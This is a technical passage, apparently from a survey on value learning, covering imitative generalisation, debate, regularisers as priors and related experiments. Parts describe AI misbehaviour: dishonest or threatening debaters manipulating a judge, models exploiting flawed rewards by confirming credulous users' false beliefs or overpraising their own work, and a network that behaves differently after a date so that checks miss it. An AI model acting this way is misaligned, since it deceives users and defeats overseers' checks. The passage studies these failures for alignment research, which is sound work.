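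AISI suggests looking for a few measurable quantities that summarise a network's state during training and show early which kind of solution it is approaching. Some evidence suggests that early training shapes a network's biases irreversibly, so these measurements may have to come early to be useful. AISI's agenda also asks for a simplicity prior whose best plans a computer could calculate in a reasonable time, so that proofs about safe learning could apply to real systems instead of Solomonoff's ideal. The prior's designers would still have to choose the language in which it measures simplicity.

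## Learning the prior from human judgement

In 2020 Christiano proposed "learning the prior" from people as a remedy for a malign prior. He suggested asking them how plausible various written accounts of the world sound and using their answers as the prior, in place of a neural network's implicit one. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, explains it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* and describes it as more of a research proposal than an algorithm, because many questions about it are still open.

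### The procedure

Suppose a forecaster has a large set D of past questions with known answers and needs to answer a different set D* about the coming years. The usual approach is to fit a network to D and run it on D*, so the answers depend on the network's inductive bias.

If D were small, the forecaster could hire someone to study it and then answer the questions in D*. If D* were too long for one person, that person could answer a random sample and a network could learn to imitate the answers. The problem is harder when D is too large for anyone to study. Christiano's solution is a text Z containing what a person would have learned from D, such as rules for extending trends, background facts and estimates of important quantities. The procedure has five steps.

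1. People read candidate texts and judge how plausible each one is. A network learns to predict these judgements, which gives Prior(Z).
2. People read a text Z and a single question x from D, and say how likely each answer y is if everything in Z is true. A network f learns to imitate them, which gives f(y | x, Z).
3. A search looks for the text Z* with the highest score, where

   score(Z) = log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z),

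   and the sum runs over all the questions and answers in D. As the search reaches new kinds of text, people judge some of those too, and both networks train on the new judgements.
4. People read Z* and answer a random sample of the questions in D*.
5. A network learns to imitate these answers and fills in the rest of D*.

The score is Bayes' theorem in logarithms. *Notes on Learning the Prior* derives it by assuming that the answers in D are independent once Z is fixed, so their likelihoods multiply. Judges only have to consider one question at a time, and they don't have to produce numbers. Barnes would ask them which of two texts or answers is more likely and fit the networks to the comparisons, as developers do with reward models.

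In ordinary training, the network itself has to generalise from D to D*. In step 4, people do this instead, with Z* in front of them, and every network works only on the kind of material it was trained on. This is why Barnes calls the scheme imitative generalisation.

The network in step 5 also has an inductive bias, but it matters much less because people can label as many random questions from D* as the network needs. If two functions disagree on a noticeable share of D*, these labels will show which one imitates people better. Barnes adds the condition that the network must be capable of learning the imitation. With a weaker network, the result would depend on both human judgement and the network's inductive bias.

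### Huskies on snow

Barnes's example uses dog photographs. The labelled photographs, D, show many breeds, and every husky is on snow. In the unlabelled photographs, D*, some huskies are on grass. The available labellers are familiar with dogs but don't know the breeds, and no guidebook exists.

A network fitted to D may learn to label any picture with many white pixels in its lower half as a husky. This rule does as well on D as a correct one, but it fails on pictures taken on grass.

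In the scheme, the search has to produce a guidebook, Z. One candidate describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. Under another, any picture with a lot of white in the bottom half shows a husky. The labellers get the right labels for photographs from D with either guidebook. They also judge how plausible each guidebook is before seeing how well it works. They have never heard of huskies, but they know that a breed's name refers to the animal and not to the ground under it, so they find the wolf description far more plausible.

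Suppose the labellers consider the wolf description 1,000 times as plausible as the alternative (an invented figure). If both guidebooks fit D equally well, the one with the wolf description scores higher by log 1,000, and more photographs of huskies on snow wouldn't change that margin. The labellers then use the winning guidebook to label a random sample of D*. When they see a husky on grass, they label it a husky because it is a fluffy, wolf-like dog. The final network trains on these labels, so its training data include huskies on grass.

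The data can still outweigh the labellers' judgement. Some huskies are hard to recognise, so suppose that a labeller with the wolf description gives the right label a probability of 0.90 on each husky photograph, while a labeller with the snow rule gives it 0.99. Each photograph then favours the snow rule by 1.1 to 1, and after 73 huskies the combined evidence outweighs the factor of 1,000 against that rule. A better guidebook would prevent this by describing the dog and adding that the photographers in this collection found all their huskies on snow. That text would fit D as well as the snow rule does and still sound sensible, but it can help only if the search finds it.

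Barnes admits that nobody needs the scheme for dogs, because people could buy a guidebook or make their own notes from the labelled photographs. The scheme would be useful where no guide exists and the pattern is too complicated for people to work out from a few examples. Even for dogs, text alone may work poorly, since people learn breeds more easily from pictures than from descriptions, so Barnes suggests adding diagrams.

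### Applying the scheme to values

Barnes and Christiano mainly had knowledge of the world in mind, but Z could also describe a person's values. D would then be a record of behaviour, where x is a situation and y is what the person did. Z would describe in ordinary words what the person cares about and believes, and which mistakes they tend to make. D* could contain situations the person has never faced, or other kinds of questions, such as whether a plan would be good for them.

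The judges would supply the human model by predicting what someone who fits the description would do. They would also judge how plausible the description is, which gives a joint prior over values and planners.

For the cake eater, one text might describe a cake lover and another a salad lover who usually takes the wrong dish. Only Prior(Z) can distinguish the two, and most judges would find the second text strange. The scheme would thus use the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say people share, without anyone having to list them. But nobody could read the resulting prior like a table of probabilities, because it would be in the judges' heads and in the network that imitates them. A critic could still read Z* and ask the judges about any other text.

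A text can also include things that a designer forgot, such as privacy, which was missing from the office robot's features. If the text states that employees avoid the counselling room to respect other people's privacy, a judge who reads it knows what privacy means in a new case. The text can also state that paid raters tend to favour long answers, so that their ratings are not taken as evidence that people value length. Both advantages apply only where people have words for what matters.

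Selecting Z by how well it predicts behaviour also runs the risk Steinhardt described, that the wrong values may predict better than the right ones. With data from enough Fridays, a text that describes a compulsive gambler as someone who loves risk could be chosen over a text about addiction, just as the snow rule can be chosen.

The scheme can also be used with only facts in Z, leaving the value judgements to people. This is closer to Barnes's purpose of helping overseers understand the consequences of what a system suggests. Suppose a system recommends a pesticide because it predicts a larger harvest, and the data it learned from also imply that the pesticide will kill the fish in a lake downstream. An overseer whose Z* contains this fact can reject the plan because of the fish, without anyone having to infer the overseer's reward function. The overseer can still judge badly, but not because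 they lacked information that the system had.

In either use, the result depends on who the judges are. In a podcast interview, Filan and Barnes (2021) discuss whether people who disagree about particular moral questions agree more about how to reason well about them. Barnes notes that many people in the field assume everyone thinks more time and information improve an ethical decision. She is less sure, because some people might say that you should first commit to a faith and then avoid arguments that could corrupt it. Judges who differ in this way might read the same description of someone's values and disagree about which parts were mistakes.

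### Searching for a long text

Gradient descent can't improve a text in small steps as it does a network's weights, and trying texts at random would take far too long. Barnes suggests that people could write or improve candidate texts, and that a network could learn to imitate them to guide the search. The whole process would have to use few more resources than fitting a network to D directly, or developers would have a strong reason to choose direct fitting instead. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes Christiano as "relatively optimistic" about solving such concrete machine learning problems, unless they turn out to be impossible.

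A short Z also limits what the scheme can achieve. People with a few pages of notes will do worse than someone who has practised on D for years, and probably worse than a network fitted to D. For better results, Z might have to be as large as a library. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares using a Z that size to answering each question after a few hours with Wikipedia, which gives answers that are still human but much better than the same person could give unaided.

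Nobody can read a whole library for each question, so Christiano proposed two aids. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of a model that imitates the person. In debate, two models argue for different answers, and a human judge decides between them. Either method could find the few relevant passages in Z, such as the pages on similar-looking breeds when someone is looking at a photograph of a fluffy grey dog.

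Barnes came to the scheme through a problem with debate. Two debaters might disagree about whether a physics problem is easier to solve with the conservation of energy or by working out all the forces. Each relies on an intuition that has worked on many past problems, but neither remembers those problems well enough to prove that it has. Reviewing the old data in every debate would be infeasible. Learning the prior would process the data once and store the conclusions in Z, where later debaters could cite them.

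But a debate about Z would have the same weaknesses as other debates. Filan and Barnes discuss a dishonest debater who makes many confusing claims containing a mistake that the honest opponent cannot locate. Barnes suspects trained debaters could do this reliably, though she says nobody has firmly established it by experiment. She also worries that a debater could persuade the judge to ignore the instructions, for instance with a threat.

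### The probability of a whole library

A person can use a few passages of Z to make a prediction, but has to consider the whole text to judge Prior(Z). Irving argues in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022) that people cannot make this judgement and that no known method can make it for them.

If Z consists of separate statements, Prior(Z) is the probability that all of them are true. For 1,000 independent statements that each have a probability of 0.99, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. This calculation is easy only because the statements are independent, which real statements rarely are. Irving lists four ways of saying that a husky is a big, fluffy dog resembling a wolf, each with an assumed probability of 0.9. If one is true, the others almost certainly are too, so the probability of all four is still about 0.9, whereas multiplying the four probabilities would give 0.66. Adding the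 unrelated statement that tomatoes are usually red, also at 0.9, lowers the joint probability to about 0.8.

Irving argues that sorting the statements into independent groups would not solve this, because a neural network can usually move from any statement to any other through a series of small changes. Some statements between the huskies and the tomatoes depend a little on both, so no clear boundary separates the groups.

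People handle such problems by thinking about a few statements at a time. Irving hopes that something similar could work for Z, if the probability of the whole text follows from the probabilities of small sets of statements. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this is not always true. In one version of its argument, the three statements are that the roll is 1 or 2, that it is 1 or 3, and that it is 1 or 4. Each has a probability of 1/2, each pair has a probability of 1/4, and all three are true together with a probability of 1/4, when the roll is 1. If the last statement is instead "the roll is 2 or 3", each statement still has a probability of 1/2 and each pair 1/4, but all three can never be true together. A debater who cited only the pairs could therefore make an impossible text seem plausible.

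Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks debate might handle this problem. Suppose one debater puts the probability of Z at 10⁻³⁰ and the other at 10⁻²⁴. They split Z in half and keep splitting whichever half they disagree on until they reach a single sentence. Irving replies that the judge must then say how likely this sentence is given everything else in Z. He adds that nobody has shown what such a debate would look like or whether a person could follow it. Shah sees such a debate as an ordinary one about a large reference work.

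Dishonest debaters could also exploit the fact that the judge sees only a small part of Z. For example, there might be 100 explanations of why someone left a job, only one of which can be true. A debater who discusses a few at a time could claim a probability of 5 per cent for each without the judge noticing that the total is 500 per cent. Irving thinks that a working version of learning the prior would have to sample widely enough to detect such errors, and that ordinary debate would not do this.

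The same applies to contradictions between separate conversations. Irving borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who argues that stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices and that a higher minimum wage makes sense only if supply responds weakly. Someone who asked a system about the two policies on different days might be told that both make sense. Evan Hubinger, who published Irving's notes, suggests that a debater should be allowed to point out what the opponent would have said in another debate. He adds that this fails if the inconsistency is spread over so many answers that no short summary can show it to a person.

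Comparing two texts that differ in one sentence seems easier than judging either as a whole, and a search that makes small edits needs only such comparisons. But a judge who reads only the edited sentence and its neighbours may miss a conflict with something hundreds of pages away. Shah warns that cleverer systems would find more arguments that exploit any approximation. Irving thinks a fixed safety margin might be enough, since the errors in some numerical calculations stay within known limits whatever input an adversary chooses.

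### When the text turns into a network

Even a very long text may leave out much of what a network learns. Barnes doubts that anyone could efficiently put into words everything a vision model knows about images, and people have even less idea how to describe what a model has learned about protein folding.

An instruction to copy the output of a certain large neural network still does very well in the search. This text gets the answers in D right, but on D* people would again be trusting the network's generalisation. Barnes therefore wants Prior(Z) to penalise such a text, so that any text explaining part of what the network has learned can outscore it. She finds it unclear how to represent Z to make this possible.

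She suggests making Z a network with written notes on what its parts do, and adjusting the weights and the notes together. For example, one note might be that neuron 327 responds to dogs' ears. If Z were only text, a blind person labelling photographs would need instructions for calculating edges and shapes pixel by pixel. With an annotated network, they could read that a photograph contains fluffy fur, pointed ears and a tail, and conclude that it probably shows a husky.

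The notes also have to be true. If a note calls a boat detector an ear detector, people who rely on it will mislabel dogs, and the text will get a low score. But calling a snow detector a husky detector causes no errors on D. Only the judges can reject that note, when they see that the detector takes input from snow and none from fur, ears or tail.

This version is close to microscope AI, an idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah in which developers train a network, find out what it has learned, and use that knowledge themselves without running the network on the task. Barnes's version searches directly for a network that people can understand. Both require putting what a large network has learned into a form people can understand, and nobody knows whether such a form exists for every network. Irving expects that Z will probably end up as the network's weights. *Notes on Learning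 the Prior* leaves open whether researchers should then work on interpretability directly.

### A single best text

The search in step 3 returns one text, Z, while a Bayesian learner would keep many hypotheses with their probabilities. Barnes told Filan that Christiano never meant Z to be a single best guess. Z can describe uncertainty. For example, it can contain a statement that each patient with a disease infects between two and three others, with every value in that range equally likely.

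The difference could matter a great deal for values. Suppose the judges give odds of 60 to 40 to two accounts of a person that predict the same behaviour. If each text can assert only one account, the likelier one is chosen, and the machine acts as if the other had a probability of zero. If a text may say "60 per cent this, 40 per cent that", log Prior(Z) has to measure how far the text departs from the judges' beliefs, so it becomes minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. The mixed text matches the judges' beliefs and scores 0, while the text that asserts the likelier account scores log 0.6, or −0.51. Both fit the data equally well, so the mixed text is chosen and the machine stays uncertain between the two accounts.

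*Notes on Learning the Prior* objects that every concrete description of the scheme seems to amount to finding the single most probable text. Letting Z contain probabilities would in principle answer this objection, but people would then have to judge a whole distribution, and Irving already doubts that they can judge a list of plain statements.

### Errors that the checks miss

Random checks can reveal common failures but usually miss rare ones. Suppose people check 10,000 of the final network's answers and then rely on it for 100,000 more. If it gives a disastrous answer once in 100,000 times on average, the checks have about a 10 per cent chance of catching one, while the chance of at least one occurring in use is about 63 per cent. Real questions also don't come from a fixed pool. A network could learn to behave differently after a certain date, and no sample taken before then would show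 it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes Shah's remark that such a system has an incentive to generalise as people do, which does not mean that it will.

Christiano accepts that sampling limits only the average error, so the scheme would need to be combined with a deliberate search for rare failures. The scheme would let people recognise a failure when they see one, because without Z* they often could not tell a good answer to a question in D* from a bad one.

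The judges also make mistakes. People are poor at estimating the probability of even simple statements, which is one reason scientists run experiments. Barnes answers that the data in D still correct the judges' errors, and that any learner needs some prior to choose among the theories that fit the data. If people decided after careful thought that a network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it.

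The search has a larger effect than that answer implies. Suppose the judges find only one text in a million far more plausible than they should. A search through a billion texts will find about a thousand of these, and it will favour them because it keeps the texts with the highest scores. The network that imitates the judges adds its own errors. Image classifiers can fail on pictures that someone has altered only slightly, and a network that scores texts may have similar weaknesses. A description of someone's values could thus get the highest score because it flatters the judges, for example by treating everyone's wish for status as a wish to help others.

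### Christiano's and Barnes's doubts

In 2021 Christiano described a much simpler plan in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. Developers would train one system both to do a task and to answer questions about the world, using only questions that people can answer reliably. They would hope that the system learned to report the information it used for the task, so that if it bought a stock because it predicted a merger, it would mention the merger when asked. But a system that learned to predict people's answers would do equally well in training, and its answers would be unreliable on questions that people cannot answer.

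Imitative generalisation was supposed to avoid this problem. In the same essay, however, Christiano wrote that Z will sometimes need neural networks to translate between what a model has learned and human language. Nobody can directly check these translations on the difficult questions, so their accuracy again depends on how a network generalises. He concluded that this brings back many of the simple plan's difficulties, but he still thought a solution would need something like imitative generalisation.

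In the interview, Barnes said more bluntly that she and her colleagues did not have "anything in mind here that actually seems like it would work". They could describe impractical versions that would do the right thing, but any of the changes that would make the scheme practical might also break it. According to Filan and Barnes, the central difficulty is finding a form for Z that people can understand and that a computer can optimise about as easily as a neural network.

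### Experiments with readable hypotheses

Researchers have tested parts of the idea on a small scale. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) studied problems in which people see a few examples, such as the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64, and judge which other numbers belong with them. A language model proposes rules in ordinary words, such as "powers of two", and Ellis's program weighs each rule by a prior and a likelihood. Ellis estimated the prior from people's judgements on such problems, and the program could then predict human judgements about numbers and sets of objects.

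This shows that a computer can fit a prior over sentences to human data and use it in Bayes' theorem. The rules are only a few words long, though, so Irving's problem of judging a whole library does not arise. Ellis also wanted to model how people learn, and so measured success by agreement with people. A value learner would need the prior to lead to correct answers in cases where people haven't yet given any.

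Biddulph and colleagues (2026) come closer to the search for Z in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*. They wanted to see what a language model learns from a faulty reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning stores what the model learns in its weights. GEPA, the method they used, changes only the system prompt, the written instructions that the model receives before each task. As they describe it, a second language model sees some of the first model's responses with their rewards and proposes better instructions. This process repeats, keeping the prompts that get the highest rewards.

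They built three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint. In the second, the reward favoured agreeing with the false beliefs of trusting users but not with those of sceptical ones. In the third, the model made chains of words and then criticised its own work, and it could get more reward by insisting that the work had no faults.

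When an optimised prompt led the model to exploit these flaws often, the prompt usually described the exploit in plain English. One prompt instructed the model to look up whether a user tended to follow advice without checking it, and to confirm the beliefs of users who did. Models that learned the same exploits through reinforcement learning mentioned them less consistently in their written reasoning. Biddulph and colleagues then had a language model delete the parts of each prompt that described the exploit. With the edited prompts, the prompted model generally exploited the reward less and did better at the intended task.

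The prompt corresponds to Z in Christiano's scheme, the first language model to the people who apply Z, and following the hints to the snow rule. The experiment supports the hope that someone who reads Z can spot a bad rule and remove it. But it has no Prior(Z), because the search optimizes only for reward and the deletion comes afterwards. A human prior would also have to rank texts that look equally innocent.

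The results also bear on the doubts about text. On two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, possibly because some strategies are hard to put into words. Deleting the main description of an exploit sometimes left phrases that still encouraged it. If a model already exploited the reward without instructions, the prompt did not necessarily mention the exploit. In a value learner, assumptions already built into the model that reads Z might likewise never appear in Z.

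One commenter on the work saw strong similarities to imitative generalisation but knew of no experiments on imitative generalisation itself. Researchers could test it directly by fitting Prior(Z) to people's judgements, choosing Z by the full score, and checking the answers on different questions. Barnes's dog photographs would be enough for a first attempt.

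## Regularisers, restricted models and training tasks in place of a stated prior

Learning the prior from human judgement remains largely untested, but developers routinely build assumptions into a system through training. They penalise large weights, limit what a model can represent, add examples, start from a rough reward function or choose practice tasks. All of these can take the place of a stated prior, though some are mathematically equivalent to one and others only analogous.

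### A penalty on large weights

A regulariser is an extra term in the training loss (the quantity that training reduces) that makes some solutions more costly whatever the data. The most common one penalises squared weights. For a reward function with weights w₁ to wₖ, training then looks for the weights that minimise

−log P(D | w) + λ Σ wᵢ²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In logarithms, Bayes' theorem is

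log P(w | D) = log P(D | w) + log P(w) + constant.

Suppose each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σ². Then log P(w) equals −Σ wᵢ²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and the most probable weights are those that minimise

−log P(D | w) + Σ wᵢ²/(2σ²).

The two problems are identical if λ = 1/(2σ²), so the penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance 1/(2λ). By the same steps, a penalty on absolute values corresponds to a Laplacian prior.

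In the cake example, let w be the amount by which the person values cake above salad, with β = 1. If the person takes cake at nine of ten meals, the best-fitting w is 2.2. With λ = 0.5, which corresponds to a variance of 1, the estimate is 1.24. After 100 meals with the same proportion of cake, the estimate is 1.99, because the evidence has grown while the penalty has stayed the same.

Many training programs average the loss over the examples instead of adding it up. A fixed λ then no longer corresponds to a fixed prior, because the matching variance is 1/(2nλ) for n examples and shrinks with every new one. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 0.32 after ten meals and still 0.32 after a million. To keep the prior fixed, the developer has to make λ proportional to 1/n.

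Even when the equation holds, training returns only the most probable weights and discards the rest of the posterior. In the ferry example, the passenger's behaviour showed only that the two piers are worth 1 on average. The penalty selects a value of 1 for each pier, because 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0², so a regulariser does rank hypotheses that fit the data equally well. But under the same Gaussian prior with variance 1, the full posterior would leave a probability of about 8 per cent that the passenger dislikes landing at the south pier. If every ferry starts going there, that probability gives a machine a reason to ask first, but a machine that keeps only the single estimate treats the value of 1 as certain.

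A penalty is easier to criticise when people know what the weights mean. A large λ on the weight for noise amounts to a claim about office workers that someone can dispute, but when the same λ is applied to the billions of weights in a neural network, nobody can tell from the penalty what it implies about the functions the network will learn.

### Leaving hypotheses out

A developer can also penalise one weight more heavily than the rest. If λ = 50 for the office robot's privacy weight, the prior variance is 0.01, and the prior density at a weight of 0.5 is about 270,000 times lower than at zero. Strong evidence can still outweigh this prior. As λ grows without limit, the variance shrinks to zero, which amounts to deleting the feature, whatever the evidence.

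A restricted model is a prior that gives probability zero to everything outside a chosen set. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) argue in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the hand-made features in most early work on inferring rewards amounted to a strong prior about what matters in a task. Researchers had to devise new features for each problem.

A restriction can be a symmetry. Suppose the office robot's reward function must stay the same when two employees swap places. This halves what the robot has to learn, because everything it observes about Ann also counts as evidence about Bob. But if Bob uses a wheelchair and needs a clear corridor, no allowed reward function describes both of them. The robot will settle on a compromise, such as a half-clear corridor, and more data will make it more confident in that compromise.

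The architecture of a network is also a restriction. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) gives convolutional networks as an example of built-in prior knowledge. These networks apply the same pattern detectors at every position in a picture, so they don't have to learn separately that a cup on the left is the same sort of thing as a cup on the right.

A restriction matches a prior only in which hypotheses it rules out. It assigns no probabilities to the hypotheses it allows, so something else has to rank them, such as a penalty or the implicit prior of the architecture and optimiser. It also can't treat a hypothesis as unlikely without excluding it entirely. However, a short list of features is easy to criticise, because anyone can read it and notice that privacy, for example, is missing. It is rarely possible to describe briefly which functions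 a large network can't represent.

### Invented examples

People often find it easier to give an example than a formula. If a developer adds a set of invented examples E to the real data D, the posterior becomes

P(R | D, E) ∝ P(D | R) × P(E | R) × P(R).

The product of the last two factors serves as the prior. If the developer uses no penalty but adds two invented meals to the ten real ones, one with cake and one with salad, the additions are equivalent to a bell-shaped prior on w with a standard deviation of about 1.8. They reduce the estimate from 2.2 to 1.6.

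The number of examples determines how strong the assumption is. To keep a reward model from favouring long answers, a developer could write 400 pairs of answers that differ only by one unit of padding and split the votes on each pair equally. In a Bradley–Terry model with a weight for length, these pairs have about the same effect as a Gaussian prior with variance 4/400 = 0.01, or a penalty with λ = 50. A critic can also read each pair and object to it.

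Invented examples can also express normative assumptions if they have the right kind of label. More examples of meals would never change the odds between the hypothesis that a person loves cake and the hypothesis that they love salad but usually pick the wrong dish. An example that describes the gambler's Friday and labels it a mistake could change odds of this kind, and such examples would supply the labels that Gorman and Armstrong say a value learner needs.

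The method can make a learner far too confident when the examples are altered copies of real ones. Müller and colleagues list this practice, called data augmentation, among the usual ways to encode prior knowledge. Copying a rater's vote onto ten paraphrases of the same two answers encodes the reasonable assumption that wording doesn't matter. But a learner that treats all eleven votes as independent evidence counts one person's opinion eleven times. If the original vote favoured one hypothesis by 2 to 1, the eleven together favour it by 2,048 to 1.

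The developer also can't be sure how broadly a neural network will generalise the assumption. After training on 400 padded pairs, a reward model may give no extra reward for repeated sentences but still reward needless headings.

### A starting reward with a learned correction

A penalty pulls weights towards zero, but the developer can choose another centre. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, split the reward for a robot into two parts,

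r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + c(s, a),

where r₀ is a rough reward function that exists before training and c is a correction that a network learns from comparisons. If the prior on r is a Gaussian centred on r₀ with variance σ², the derivation above gives a penalty of c²/(2σ²), so small corrections cost little and large ones a lot. (Developers use a related penalty to keep a tuned language model near its base model.)

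In their experiments, Cao and colleagues replace this penalty with a function that keeps the correction between −1 and 1. The implied prior now gives zero probability to any reward outside a band around r₀, and within the band only the network's biases favour a small correction over a large one.

The revised study covers eight simulated tasks, six with a robot arm and two with walking robots, with ten random seeds for each. A program with access to the true reward answers the comparisons. Cao and colleagues tried three kinds of starting reward: simple handwritten formulas (such as the distance from the gripper to the object), code written by the language model GPT-5, and a reward inferred from demonstrations. With all three, the robots needed fewer comparisons than with PEBBLE, a standard method without a starting reward. In a test on two of the arm tasks, robots trained on the starting reward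 alone succeeded at most 60 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent when a learned correction was added.

The starting reward helped most when some of the answers were wrong. The table shows success rates on a task in which the arm has to press a button:

| Starting reward | 10% of answers wrong | 15% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Written by hand | 98.8% | 46.0% |
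| Written by GPT-5 | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Inferred from demonstrations | 46.5% | 28.8% |

We would expect this of a prior. There is less evidence from people. When five volunteers answered 400 comparisons about opening a window, the robot with a hand-written starting reward learned faster than PEBBLE. On a physical arm, policies trained in simulation with a starting reward picked up a cube and carried it to a target in 85 per cent of trials after 600,000 training steps, while PEBBLE's never succeeded.

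GPT-5's rewards worked best on the state-based arm tasks but worked poorly in a walking task. When asked for a reward that would make a two-legged robot walk, GPT-5 correctly chose forward speed, upright posture and height, but it added them together, so a robot that stood still at the right height earned half of the maximum. The benchmark's own formula multiplies posture by a term for speed, so standing still earns only a sixth. The correction had to cancel part of the starting reward before the robot could learn to walk, and learning was slower than with a hand-written formula that only rewarded staying upright.

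Anyone who reads GPT-5's few lines of code can find this mistake, and Cao and colleagues use the code to explain it. In this respect, a starting reward is as open to criticism as a stated prior. But the correction is a neural network, so nobody can read the final reward in the same way. The method also doesn't produce a posterior.

Cao and colleagues also reversed the sign of a hand-written reward. The robot still learned to press the button every time, because the correction network receives the value of r₀ as an input and could learn that lower was better. On a door-unlocking task, learning was slower with the reversed reward than with no starting reward. The learner could detect the wrong sign from the comparisons only because it assumed that whoever answers prefers the better behaviour.

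### Practice on tasks drawn from a prior

A prior can also determine what a network is trained on. Müller and colleagues train what they call prior-data fitted networks this way. In each round, a program draws a task from a prior, generates a small dataset for it and hides one label. The network receives the rest of the dataset and assigns a probability to each possible value of the hidden label. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the true value. After many rounds, the network takes a real dataset as input and makes predictions without further training.

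To see why this leads to Bayesian predictions, write D for the visible data, x for the question, y for the hidden label and q for the network's probabilities. The expected loss is

E[−log q(y | x, D)].

Now consider all the rounds in which the network sees the same D and x. Among these rounds, y occurs with probability

P(y | x, D) = Σₜ P(y | x, t) × P(t | D),

where t runs over the tasks. This is the Bayesian prediction, since it averages the tasks' predictions by their posterior probabilities. The expected loss for these rounds is

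−Σ_y P(y | x, D) log q(y | x, D),

which equals the entropy of P plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to q. The network can't change the entropy. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals P, so the loss is lowest when the network gives the Bayesian prediction.

In the cake example, a program could simulate people, half of whom like cake (hypothesis A) and half of whom are indifferent (hypothesis B). Among the simulated people who took cake at nine of ten meals, about 94 per cent are cake lovers, and 72 per cent take cake at the next meal. A network minimises its loss on this group by predicting 0.72. If only one simulated person in a hundred is a cake lover, the best prediction for the same record is 0.53. The network never applies Bayes' theorem explicitly, and nobody has to write the prior as a formula for it.

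Müller and colleagues checked the method on Gaussian processes, for which the exact answer is known, and the network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. They then made the smoothness and scale of the functions uncertain, which rules out an exact calculation. The network came closer to the correct prediction than two standard approximations, and it was more than 200 times as fast as either. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes this as moving the computation needed for inference from each new dataset to a single long training run.

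Later tests support the result within limits. In *Universal priors* (2026), a transformer trained on simulated tasks came very close to the exact Bayesian estimate in cases simple enough for that estimate to be computed. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that the match gets worse when the data have more dimensions and the prior mixes more kinds of task, and a prior over human values would involve many of both.

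### Simulated people with known values

A value learner can be trained to predict what a person values instead of what the person does next. The labels come from simulation, because no record of real behaviour contains the person's values. Laidlaw and colleagues used such labels to train their Minecraft assistant.

Training tasks can settle questions that behavioural data cannot. Suppose 99 of every 100 simulated people who mostly take cake are cake lovers, and one is a salad lover who picks the wrong dish. Their choices look the same, but the training program records what each person prefers, so the network learns to give cake a probability of 0.99 and salad 0.01. It ranks the two hypotheses in the intended order and keeps its uncertainty, which a regulariser doesn't do. The probabilities still depend entirely on the proportions and the model of human error that the simulation's designer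 chose.

A critic can read the program that generates the tasks, or look at a sample of the simulated people it produces. Changing the prior after training takes more work than changing one stated as a formula. Someone who disagrees with a stated prior of 0.01 can put in 0.5 and redo the calculation in a minute, but someone who disagrees with the simulation usually has to retrain the network.

### Cases that the training tasks left out

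The derivation guarantees nothing about data that never come up in training, because Müller and colleagues' formal result applies only where the prior defines a prediction. If a real person does something that has probability zero in the simulation, such as refusing both dishes, Bayes' theorem gives zero divided by zero. The network will still produce an answer, but that answer will depend on its architecture and how its training went.

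Possible but rare data cause a similar problem. Someone who strictly alternates between cake and salad for thirty meals fits neither type of simulated person well. The exact Bayesian prediction for the next meal stays close to one half. Only about one simulated person in two billion would produce this record, so the network was almost certainly never trained on it. The network might predict one half, or it might continue the alternation. The prior doesn't support continuing the alternation, but that prediction would probably be right.

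The guarantee also holds only on average. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* defines Bayes-optimality as the lowest average regret over the distribution of tasks, which allows large errors on rare tasks. If the simulation contains few people with unusual values, errors about those people add little to the loss, so training does little to correct these errors, especially when the network has limited capacity.

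### A prior stored in the starting weights

Some methods use training tasks to find good initial weights for a network, which then goes through ordinary training on the real data. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) did this with a prior over formal languages (sets of strings that follow a rule) that favours rules with short definitions. In each of 25,000 rounds, a copy of the network trained on a language drawn from the prior, and the original network's weights moved in the direction that would have improved the copy's predictions on new strings.

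The resulting network learned formal languages from a few examples, much as a Bayesian model does. It also learned from ordinary English text, which a Bayesian model can't easily handle. It did better than a standard network on recursion (phrases nested inside phrases of the same kind).

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that a good starting point is not a prior. A prior stays in the calculation and is balanced against the data, whereas the starting weights affect only where training begins. McCoy and Griffiths trained on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued for 55 passes, the network fitted the training strings better and new strings worse.

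A simple case shows how stopping early can imitate a prior. Suppose the loss is a parabola with its lowest point at m, training starts at w₀, and each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance. After k steps the weight is

m + 0.9ᵏ × (w₀ − m).

After 5 steps, the starting point still contributes 59 per cent of the result, and after 50 steps about half of one per cent. A Gaussian prior centred on w₀ also gives a weighted average of w₀ and m, so for any number of steps, some prior variance gives the same result. But that variance grows with each step, so the equivalent prior weakens during training even if no new data arrive. Xu and colleagues note that the match is exact only for losses of this shape and is rough for deep networks.

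Well and colleagues also question the original measure of success, which covered only the 25 most frequent strings of each language. In one of the languages, each string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 a's, the network predicted the end of the string correctly for up to 38 a's, then stopped too early on longer strings. With 100,000 training strings, it was correct only up to 45 a's. The Bayesian model had found the rule itself, which works for any length. Networks of this type can count, so the failure lies in the solution that training found.

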